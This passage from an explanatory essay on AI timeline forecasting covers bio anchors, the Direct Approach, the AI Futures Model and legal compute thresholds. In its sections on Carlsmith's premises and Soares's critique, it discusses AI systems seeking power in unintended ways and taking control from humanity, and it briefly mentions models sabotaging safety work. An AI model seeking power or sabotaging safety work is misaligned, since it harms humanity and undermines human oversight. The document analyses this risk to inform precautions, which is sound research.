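Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimize directly for a task that no model can yet do. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found instead that progress is faster at the frontier than on easy tasks such as AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

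Many critics had attacked the anchors instead. The evolution anchor, for example, came to about 10^45 FLOP and counted only nematode worms, because all other animals together added so little. But the very high and very low anchors roughly offset each other, and keeping only the brain-sized model that plans over hours to days barely changes the result. The anchors also matter less when effective compute grows faster. If the requirement is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date moves by 5.4 years at 3.6x growth a year and by 2.9 years at 10.7x.

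Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, objected that some new approach to AI would make the calculation irrelevant. None had done so by 2026. But he also argued that the date would be earlier than 2050, because either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would find something better in the meantime. This part of his argument looks right.

Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restated its assumption that computing will keep getting cheaper, because if it does, any required amount eventually becomes affordable. The blog's reply is that a model can depend on an assumption and still be useful for calculating a date. Nostalgebraist also said, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and this criticism turned out to be more important.

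Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as algorithmic progress. Using ranges instead would have spread the dates out. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030. That matches current opinion, but it doesn't confirm the anchors, because nobody has yet trained a system that would show what the requirement is.

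### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, also compares available and required compute, but it estimates the required compute from a scaling law instead of from the brain. Even a perfect predictor of human text would have an error of L₀, the minimum in the scaling law. Each time the gap between a model's error and L₀ halves, a reader needs about twice as much text to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI extrapolates the scaling law to estimate how much compute a model would need to imitate people over texts as long as a demanding piece of work, such as a scientific paper. A model that can do this could presumably do the work.

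The requirement may be too high, because a model can do a job well without writing exactly as a person would. It may also be too low if important work involves skills that text does not record. The law was also fitted to much smaller models than the ones in question.

With Epoch AI's default inputs, the median date for transformative AI is 2036, and the probability that it arrives by 2050 is 70%. The defaults extend historical trends, and the researchers say the results are not their overall view.

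### What happened when tournament forecasters supplied the inputs

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), who gave the widely differing extinction estimates discussed earlier, also forecast AI spending and algorithmic progress. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* uses these forecasts in the Direct Approach and leaves the other inputs, including the compute requirement, unchanged. The table converts the rates of algorithmic progress into yearly multiples.

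| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress per year | 1.6x–4.5x | 1.2x–1.6x | 1.4x–1.7x |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34%–91% | 6%–11% | 6%–20% |
| **Results** | | | |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Transformative AI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
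| *Stated directly, by 2070* | – | 3.75% | 16% |

One sentence in the post also gives the results for 2070 as 35% and 46%, which conflicts with the post's tables. Hadshar got 35% by putting the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, so that figure was probably carried over by mistake. All versions of the results are far above the 3.75% and 16% that the two groups gave when asked directly.

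Slower expected growth in spending and algorithms therefore explains only part of the superforecasters' doubt. If the 53% is the chance that someone could afford enough compute by 2070, and transformative AI cannot arrive without that compute, their 3.75% implies a 7% chance of transformative AI once the compute is affordable. The same calculation gives 25% for the experts. Most of the disagreement must concern the compute requirement, or what happens after developers can meet it.

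Definitions explain some of this. Under the survey's definition, AI is transformative only once the world economy becomes 15% larger than in any earlier year, and an AI could be able to do most work long before then. Asked about AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as much, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070. On another question, they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

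The direct answers aren't a reliable standard either. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of such growth by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and the experts gave 16% and 10%. Both pairs are inconsistent, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

Forecasts of the inputs have also been inaccurate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train by August 2022, so the superforecasters' figure of $35 million for 2024 was too low before the tournament ended. Spending on the largest runs has since grown about 3.5x a year, faster than even Epoch AI's default range. A forecaster who distrusts a model's output should work out which step she rejects, because correcting her spending forecast should change her mind a lot if she had been counting on slow growth in spending, but hardly at all if she rejects the compute requirement.

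### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project thinks benchmark trends are now better evidence than comparisons with the brain. Its model simulates a leading AI company, repeating this loop:

1. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do.
2. Human and AI coding, together with compute for experiments, determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. The value of those experiments depends on research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
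4. The research improves algorithms, though each further improvement takes more effort.
5. Better algorithms and more chips raise effective compute.

The model has three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In the third, AI improves itself until it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and eventually far better.

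Progress in the third stage depends on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's December 2025 settings, improvements in taste alone were not quite enough to offset this difficulty in the median case, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings became shorter.

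The loop cannot determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three "anchors" that the authors began using in August 2026 to estimate that amount.

One method is to extend METR's time-horizon trend to the task length at which the forecaster thinks AI could replace a coding team. Nobody knows what that length is. Daniel Kokotajlo had put it at three years (at 80% success), but in April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that he had cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

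**Revenue.** The leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster guesses how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring in, then finds the corresponding score on the index. A cruder method extrapolates revenue over time. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1x a year. At that pace they would earn $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much compute a company sells instead of using for research.

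**Coding uplift.** The forecaster estimates how much AI speeds up software engineers now, how fast that speedup is growing, and how large it would be with an Automated Coder. The authors give this anchor the most weight because its target is clearer.

Kokotajlo was struck that his three anchors gave almost the same date. But he had chosen the settings for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three forecasts by different people would be.

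### A version that fits on one line

The uplift anchor has a simple version that needs no simulation. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so the quantity to extend is uplift minus one. If it doubles every d months, the time until uplift rises from U₀ to U₁ is

t = d × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. The ratio is 19/1, or 4.25 doublings, so the Automated Coder arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

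| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The target affects the date least, and it is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. Varying the present uplift across the range in the table moves the date by 20 months, and every value in that range had some support in August. METR's trial data suggested a minimum of about 1.04x, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in April.

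Staff surveys are more useful for the doubling time. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. The authors lengthened this to about 3.5 months because one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, accounted for part of the rise. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

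If staff always report twice the true gain, the estimated doubling time is unaffected, but the forecast date is too early by one doubling, or 5 months. If their exaggeration has grown over time, the estimated doubling time is also too short.

### Eight parameters instead of thirty-three

The full AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR wanted to know whether a simpler one would give similar dates, and wrote one with eight. Its two equations are

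S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute, and the higher β is, the faster improvements become harder to find. σ is the S-curve used for benchmark scores, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

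The term 1/(1 − f) appears because people move their time to the tasks AI can't do. If AI does half the tasks almost instantly, people have twice as much time for the rest. At 95% automation they have 20 times as much, and at 99%, 100 times.

Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range. He assumed that compute was growing 2.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency 5x, so effective compute was growing 13x. If that rate stayed constant, the date of 99% automation would depend only on v:

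| Value of 1/v | 99% automation |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (fastest) | start of 2029 |
| 2.85 (middle) | late 2031 |
| 4.2 (slowest) | spring 2034 |

In the full calculation, automation speeds up research, while harder problems and slower growth in compute after 2029 hold it back. The median date is 2032, and it depends most on v and β. The balance between labour and compute hardly affects the date, because both are growing quickly.

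Kwa made several assumptions that delay automation. In his model, AI never automates every task, and research taste is not a separate skill that can become superhuman. In the larger model, automation of coding follows a curve that passes 100%, so eventually no human coders are needed.

Kwa concludes that the larger model's main results are fairly robust to simplification, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. The exercise can't support conclusions this strong, because both models assume that effective compute turns smoothly into automation, and dropping 25 parameters does not test that assumption. Kwa also could not test his model on past data, because AI automated too little research before 2025.

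The smaller model's main advantage is that a reader can see why it gives a particular date. In the larger model, according to Kwa, a single setting for whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

### The November 2026 revision

After METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its earlier level. Three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

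Each simulation uses a different random set of inputs, so rather than immediately rebuild the model, they kept only the simulations whose acceleration matched the new estimate and looked at when those reached each milestone. Among these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also tried requiring an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, which gave later dates because an acceleration that was already noticeable in May has risen less steeply since.

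They compared this with several simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Matching simulations | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

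All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The methods share much of their evidence. Most rely on data from Anthropic, so an error in the company's scores or surveys would affect several rows.

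Discarding every simulation that does not match also treats the estimate of 1.7x as certain. METR would not have been surprised if the overall speed-up were really 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be only 1.24x, and many slower simulations would match.

A forecaster can allow for this doubt with Bayes' rule. Suppose she starts by giving a 4% probability to the fast simulations and 96% to the slow ones. If METR's findings are ten times as likely in a fast world as in a slow one, the probability of a fast world rises to 0.04 × 10/(0.04 × 10 + 0.96), or 29%. It would reach 50% if the findings were 24 times as likely. Someone who found the model less convincing would start above 4% and need less evidence to reach 50%.

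A surprise of this size may also mean that the model is wrong. The simulations that match the observed pace are unusual, and they may match it for the wrong reasons. In the median matching simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026, a claim that researchers could test. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

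Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He asks why forecasters needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. If he is right, some of the November change corrects forecasters' earlier failure to update, and they should not expect each new report to move their dates as far.

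### Assuming that nobody slows down

The 2027 dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before August 2026, the authors' documentation implied that they had allowed for such a slowdown, but some of them were assuming that none would happen. They then decided to forecast how soon each milestone would arrive if development went as fast as technically feasible.

This forecast assumes no slowdown, so a government or company that wants the overall probability also needs to estimate the chance of a slowdown and the chance of reaching the milestone if one happens. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening. Her overall probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 15% = 51%.

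The chance of a slowdown probably also depends on the pace of progress. Governments and companies are more likely to intervene if AI appears to be close to automating research, and the authors themselves are calling for a pause. A forecaster who treats the two as unrelated will give too much probability to the earliest dates. She should also decide in advance how to score the forecast if a slowdown happens, because a late arrival would then be weak evidence of whether the conditional forecast was right.

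### Inputs that are wrong together

A simulation that draws every input independently tends to give too narrow a range of dates, because in reality the inputs often rise or fall together. If investors lost interest in AI, for example, developers would buy fewer chips and run fewer of the experiments that improve algorithms.

Suppose a milestone needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Compute adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.15. The central estimate is 6/1.1 = 5.5 years. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total growth rate is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21, and one standard deviation either way gives 4.6 to 6.8 years. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 0.30 and the range widens to 4.3 to 7.5 years.

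Cotra's smaller errors were in the same direction as her large one, so they increased the total error. Kwa samples each of his basic assumptions independently of the others, so his range is probably too narrow.

The AI Futures Model links some inputs, so simulations in which AI improves quickly at coding also tend to have it improve quickly at research taste. As a result, early dates tend to come with faster progress afterwards. Its predecessor, published with the *AI 2027* scenario, assumed very rapid self-improvement. Self-improvement was at least as fast in 17% of the December 2025 simulations, and in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo is not sure the link is right, because if AI took longer to arrive, developers would have far more chips by then and progress could be extremely fast.

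### How the shape of the curve can decide the date

The *AI 2027* model also shows how much can depend on the choice of curve. Its authors gave about 40% probability to an exponential trend in time horizons and about 40% to a faster one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, worked out what the faster curve implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

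t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As in the earlier example of shrinking doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. Here that happens after 45 months, regardless of the starting horizon or the target.

The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes. Reaching 250 hours, about a month and a half of work, takes ten doublings and 29 months. If AI could initially manage only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 46 doublings, but they would take less than 45 months. Starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the result by only about 15 months, compared with more than 13 years on an exponential curve with the same first doubling time. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the actual simulation, and the most common date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

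titotal, a computational physicist, also objected that the authors had fixed the 10% figure without allowing any uncertainty in it. They had argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, because the longer tasks need few additional skills. titotal doubts this. Long projects seem to need years of experience, and there are far fewer examples of them to train on.

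Like Redwood Research, the AI 2027 forecasters expect some acceleration mainly because they think AI's time horizon will eventually become infinite. That argument supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but not this particular curve or its date. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and a later version of the model allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure. A commenter on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argued that a flawed probabilistic model is still better than none, as long as one also allows for unknown errors.

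The choice of curve still mattered in the December 2025 model. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to an exponential trend delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months with that trend brought it back to 2030. A forecaster should therefore run her model with at least two plausible curves and report the date each one gives. If she combines the results from two curves into one distribution, the median may fall between two groups of dates, where neither curve puts much probability.

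### Changing the answer by hand

Forecasters usually adjust a model's output for things it leaves out. In December 2025 Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. According to the AI Futures Project, he had made a similar adjustment to the *AI 2027* model, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had. Kokotajlo kept his median but widened the range in both directions.

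Lifland had good reason to distrust the earlier model. With median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 version predicted one in December 2031. New estimates of the inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the inclusion of experiment compute each added about one year. The largest change, about two years, came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The earlier model had not accounted for ideas becoming harder to find, and it also contained a programming error.

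Eleven months later, the evidence from Anthropic showed AI speeding up research much more than the corrected model had predicted. The corrections may still have been right, since the old model could have been closer by luck, but unknown mistakes can make forecast dates too late as well as too early. Always lengthening the forecast to allow for unknown mistakes assumes that they usually make dates too early, and that assumption needs its own justification.

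Forecasters can make some adjustments precise enough that anyone who disagrees can change the numbers and see how far the date moves. In August, Brendan Halstead thought the model ignored steps that might delay progress after the Automated Coder, so he gave a 25% chance that the next stage, up to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, would take at least six months whatever the simulation showed. He also capped the stage's length at two, five or ten years in some simulations, because the model ignores AI's effect on chip design and production.

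## From dates to the probability and size of harm

A forecaster who thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 still has to estimate how likely it is to do harm. That depends on whether such systems will behave as intended, who will use them, and whether people can correct failures in time. She can use the date as one premise in a chain, or ask people how likely harm is if a capability arrives. Governments and companies often avoid making this estimate by setting a threshold at which precautions begin.

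### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith estimates the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. The table calls these "advanced systems". Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it being true.

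| Premise | Probability | Why it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Simpler or more specialized systems may do most jobs |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of these tendencies |
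| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may respond to earlier, smaller failures |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain even a trillion-dollar failure |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future anyway |

The product is

0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.051

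or about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not publish new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell which of them had changed.

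### What an earlier date changes

The first premise now looks much more likely than it did in 2021. Raising it from 65% to 95% and leaving the others unchanged gives 7.5%. Even raising it to 100% would give only 7.9%.

This calculation probably understates the effect of an earlier date, because the later premises depend on when the systems arrive. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because fifty years gives people a long time to learn how to build safe systems. If AI capabilities rise very quickly, people also have less time to learn from failures and correct them, and a few months' lead gives a developer or AI system a larger advantage over its rivals.

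A forecaster can include this by giving each period its own probability of catastrophe:

risk = P(early) × P(catastrophe if early) + P(late) × P(catastrophe if late)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that advanced systems will arrive before 2035 and a 45% chance that they will arrive between 2035 and 2070. She thinks an early arrival carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and a late one 5%, so her total risk is 0.2 × 15% + 0.45 × 5% = 5.3%. After seeing new evidence, she revises the chances of early and late arrival to 70% and 25%, and her total risk rises to 0.7 × 15% + 0.25 × 5% = 11.8%. If she had raised the overall chance of arrival from 65% to 95% but kept the same ratio of early to late arrivals, she would have got only 7.7%. Early arrivals now account for 10.5 percentage points of the total instead of 3, so she should also want precautions in place much sooner.

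Earlier arrival could be safer in some respects. Kokotajlo pointed out about the AI Futures Model that developers would have far more chips after a later start, and progress from then on could be extremely fast. A forecaster who thinks this matters can lower the estimated risk for early arrival or raise it for late arrival.

### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Carlsmith's method in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Carlsmith had himself warned that adding premises tends to lower the final probability, but Soares thought he had not corrected for this enough. If people try to sound reasonably uncertain and give each step about 50%, the result for n steps is about 1 in 2^n, whatever the subject, or 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these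 figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from splitting the argument into steps.

His main explanation is that people do not update enough as they go down the list. If the first few steps of a specific prediction come true, whoever made it probably understood something important, so the remaining steps become much more likely.

This effect can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AI is dangerous by nature. If it is, each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance at the outset, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the correct chance that all six happen is 0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.1^6, or 27%. After the first step happens, she should give the second an 82% chance, because she has probably learned that AI is dangerous. Multiplying conditional probabilities is therefore valid,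 but only if she estimates each one as if the earlier steps had already happened.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against this in an appendix. He reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%, and also rewrote it as a list of ways humanity could avoid catastrophe. Soares thought the list didn't help, because any one item would be enough for survival, and moderate probabilities for several items always make survival look likely. He suggested also writing survival as a chain of conditions that must all hold. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had only a 22.5% chance of survival.

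Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many separate things to happen, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. In those cases, he argued, multiplying the probabilities is correct. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument where it naturally separates and making any common cause its own premise. He thought the argument about AI needed at least two or three steps, since developers have to build the systems and people then have to lose control of them. He also doubted that survival required all three of Soares's conditions. For example, a research community that was not very competent might still solve an easy problem.

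Both are partly right. Soares identifies a real bias, but we can't infer the size of the risk from it, because a chain of survival conditions is biased in the opposite direction. A forecaster can write both chains and compare the results. If she gets 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, 72.5% is unaccounted for, and she has to reconsider her figures.

Soares's probabilities for the three premises were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The table compares them with Carlsmith's. The last column shows how much of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from each premise, measured on a logarithmic scale.

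| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build advanced systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 9% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 35% |
| Unsafe systems take power on a catastrophic scale | 20% | 95% | 55% |

Timing therefore explains less than a tenth of their direct disagreement. Its indirect effect may be larger, since Soares would be much more optimistic if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

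Soares and Carlsmith differ most on what would happen once unsafe systems were in use. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so humanity would probably get no warning on that scale. He also expects people to waste any warning they do get, as he thinks they did with COVID, which cost about $10 trillion without leading to a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling, but points out that much smaller nuclear accidents provoked strong reactions. He thinks an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

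Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument without having seen Carlsmith's numbers. He got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. This is close to Carlsmith's figure but supports it only weakly, because both estimates use the same six steps and would share any bias that comes from them.

### Asking what happens if progress speeds up

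Researchers can ask forecasters how likely harm is assuming a capability has arrived, instead of asking for a whole chain of forecasts. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.

The survey was about a threefold acceleration of AI progress. METR defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if effective compute grew 12x a year over those six years, it would have to grow at least 12³, or 1,728x, a year over the two-year period.

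The participants estimated the probability of this on its own, and then under several assumptions about what AI could do:

- **AI outdoes human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects.** The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved from 20%.
- **AI beats people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day.** Neither group changed its estimate much, because many participants already expected this by 2027.
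- **A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers.** The experts then thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The two groups still disagreed about harm. For every extreme event in the survey, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Doubling, for example, would add 18 percentage points to an expert estimate of 18% but only 0.4 points to a superforecaster estimate of 0.4%.

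The participants' written reasons help explain the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about whether it meant that, and thought that technical and physical barriers, and people's efforts to intervene, would prevent such large changes. To narrow the gap, researchers could ask about those barriers, for example by asking how quickly companies could build power stations and factories if AI did all the design work.

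METR treats the results as only suggestive. With so few participants, one or two people could move a median considerably, and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. METR chose the eight experts for their technical research or their experience in forecasting AI, so they were not typical of AI researchers. Some participants also seem to have understood the questions differently.

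### A larger survey on economic effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger group. It surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy in each.

In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can do years of research in months or days. The median expert gave the rapid scenario a 10% chance. Even if it happened, the experts expected the economy to grow by only about 4% a year, compared with 2.5% without any assumption about AI. In that scenario, they expected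 the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of that fall to AI.

The researchers wanted to know whether the experts' forecasts varied because of different beliefs about AI progress or about its effects, so they split the total variance of the pooled forecasts into four parts. The table gives the results for the forecasts of economic growth by economists and AI experts combined.

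| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 79.1% | 69.1% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 15.5% | 26.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The largest part of the variance came from each person's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how a given level of AI progress would affect the economy contributed much more than disagreement about how fast AI would progress, which contributed very little.

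The result for 2050 could make economic effects seem more important than they are. The scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, so different expectations about AI between 2030 and 2050 count as disagreement within a scenario. The result for 2030 mostly avoids this problem and shows the same pattern.

The result also depends on how much forecasters expect growth to differ between scenarios. An example used to illustrate the method has two imaginary forecasters. One gives the rapid scenario a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. In this example, differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. The real experts expected AI progress to affect growth much less, so learning which scenario was coming would not have changed their forecasts much.

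Economic growth is a poor guide to catastrophe, but according to both surveys, better forecasts of capabilities would leave most of the disagreement about consequences unresolved.

### Legal thresholds based on training compute

Governments have to decide which AI models need extra precautions while forecasters still disagree about the risk, and some laws base this decision on training compute. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that its model should be exempt, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to models that used less compute. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers that train models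 with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue.

Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. But lawmakers use it as a rough substitute for capability, and capability as a rough substitute for harm.

The first substitution becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If they become 3x more efficient each year, a developer can match a 2024 model that took 10^25 FLOP with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP two years later. At 10x a year, 10^23 FLOP would be enough. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and give it some of the same abilities with much less compute. The 10^25 FLOP threshold also covers more and more models that are well behind the best. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 77 models would exceed it by the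 end of 2026.

A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should raise the compute threshold as training runs grow. One who wants to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, should lower it as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for that ability. Those models remain dangerous after better ones appear. A single threshold therefore cannot serve both purposes for long. A forecast of how many models will pass the threshold is also little help in estimating the risk unless the forecaster estimates what those models can do.

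### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses capabilities instead of compute. The policy is voluntary, and one of its thresholds concerns AI that automates research. Anthropic will consider the threshold met if either of these is true:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
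2. AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is automating research.

The second condition has two parts. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice the normal rate. It compares this pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

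In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow 3x a year, so effective compute grows 9x. Doubling that pace would mean growth of about 81x (9²) a year. Readers of an earlier version of the policy could have taken the threshold to mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress, which is usually a much larger change.

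The threshold is a proxy for danger from other capabilities. If AI research speeds up greatly, models could soon gain the ability to help make weapons or sabotage safety work, and developers would have less time to prepare. Anthropic is also concerned about rapid automated research in energy, robotics and weapons. For now it measures only AI research, because current models are probably best at that kind of research and progress there is easier to assess.

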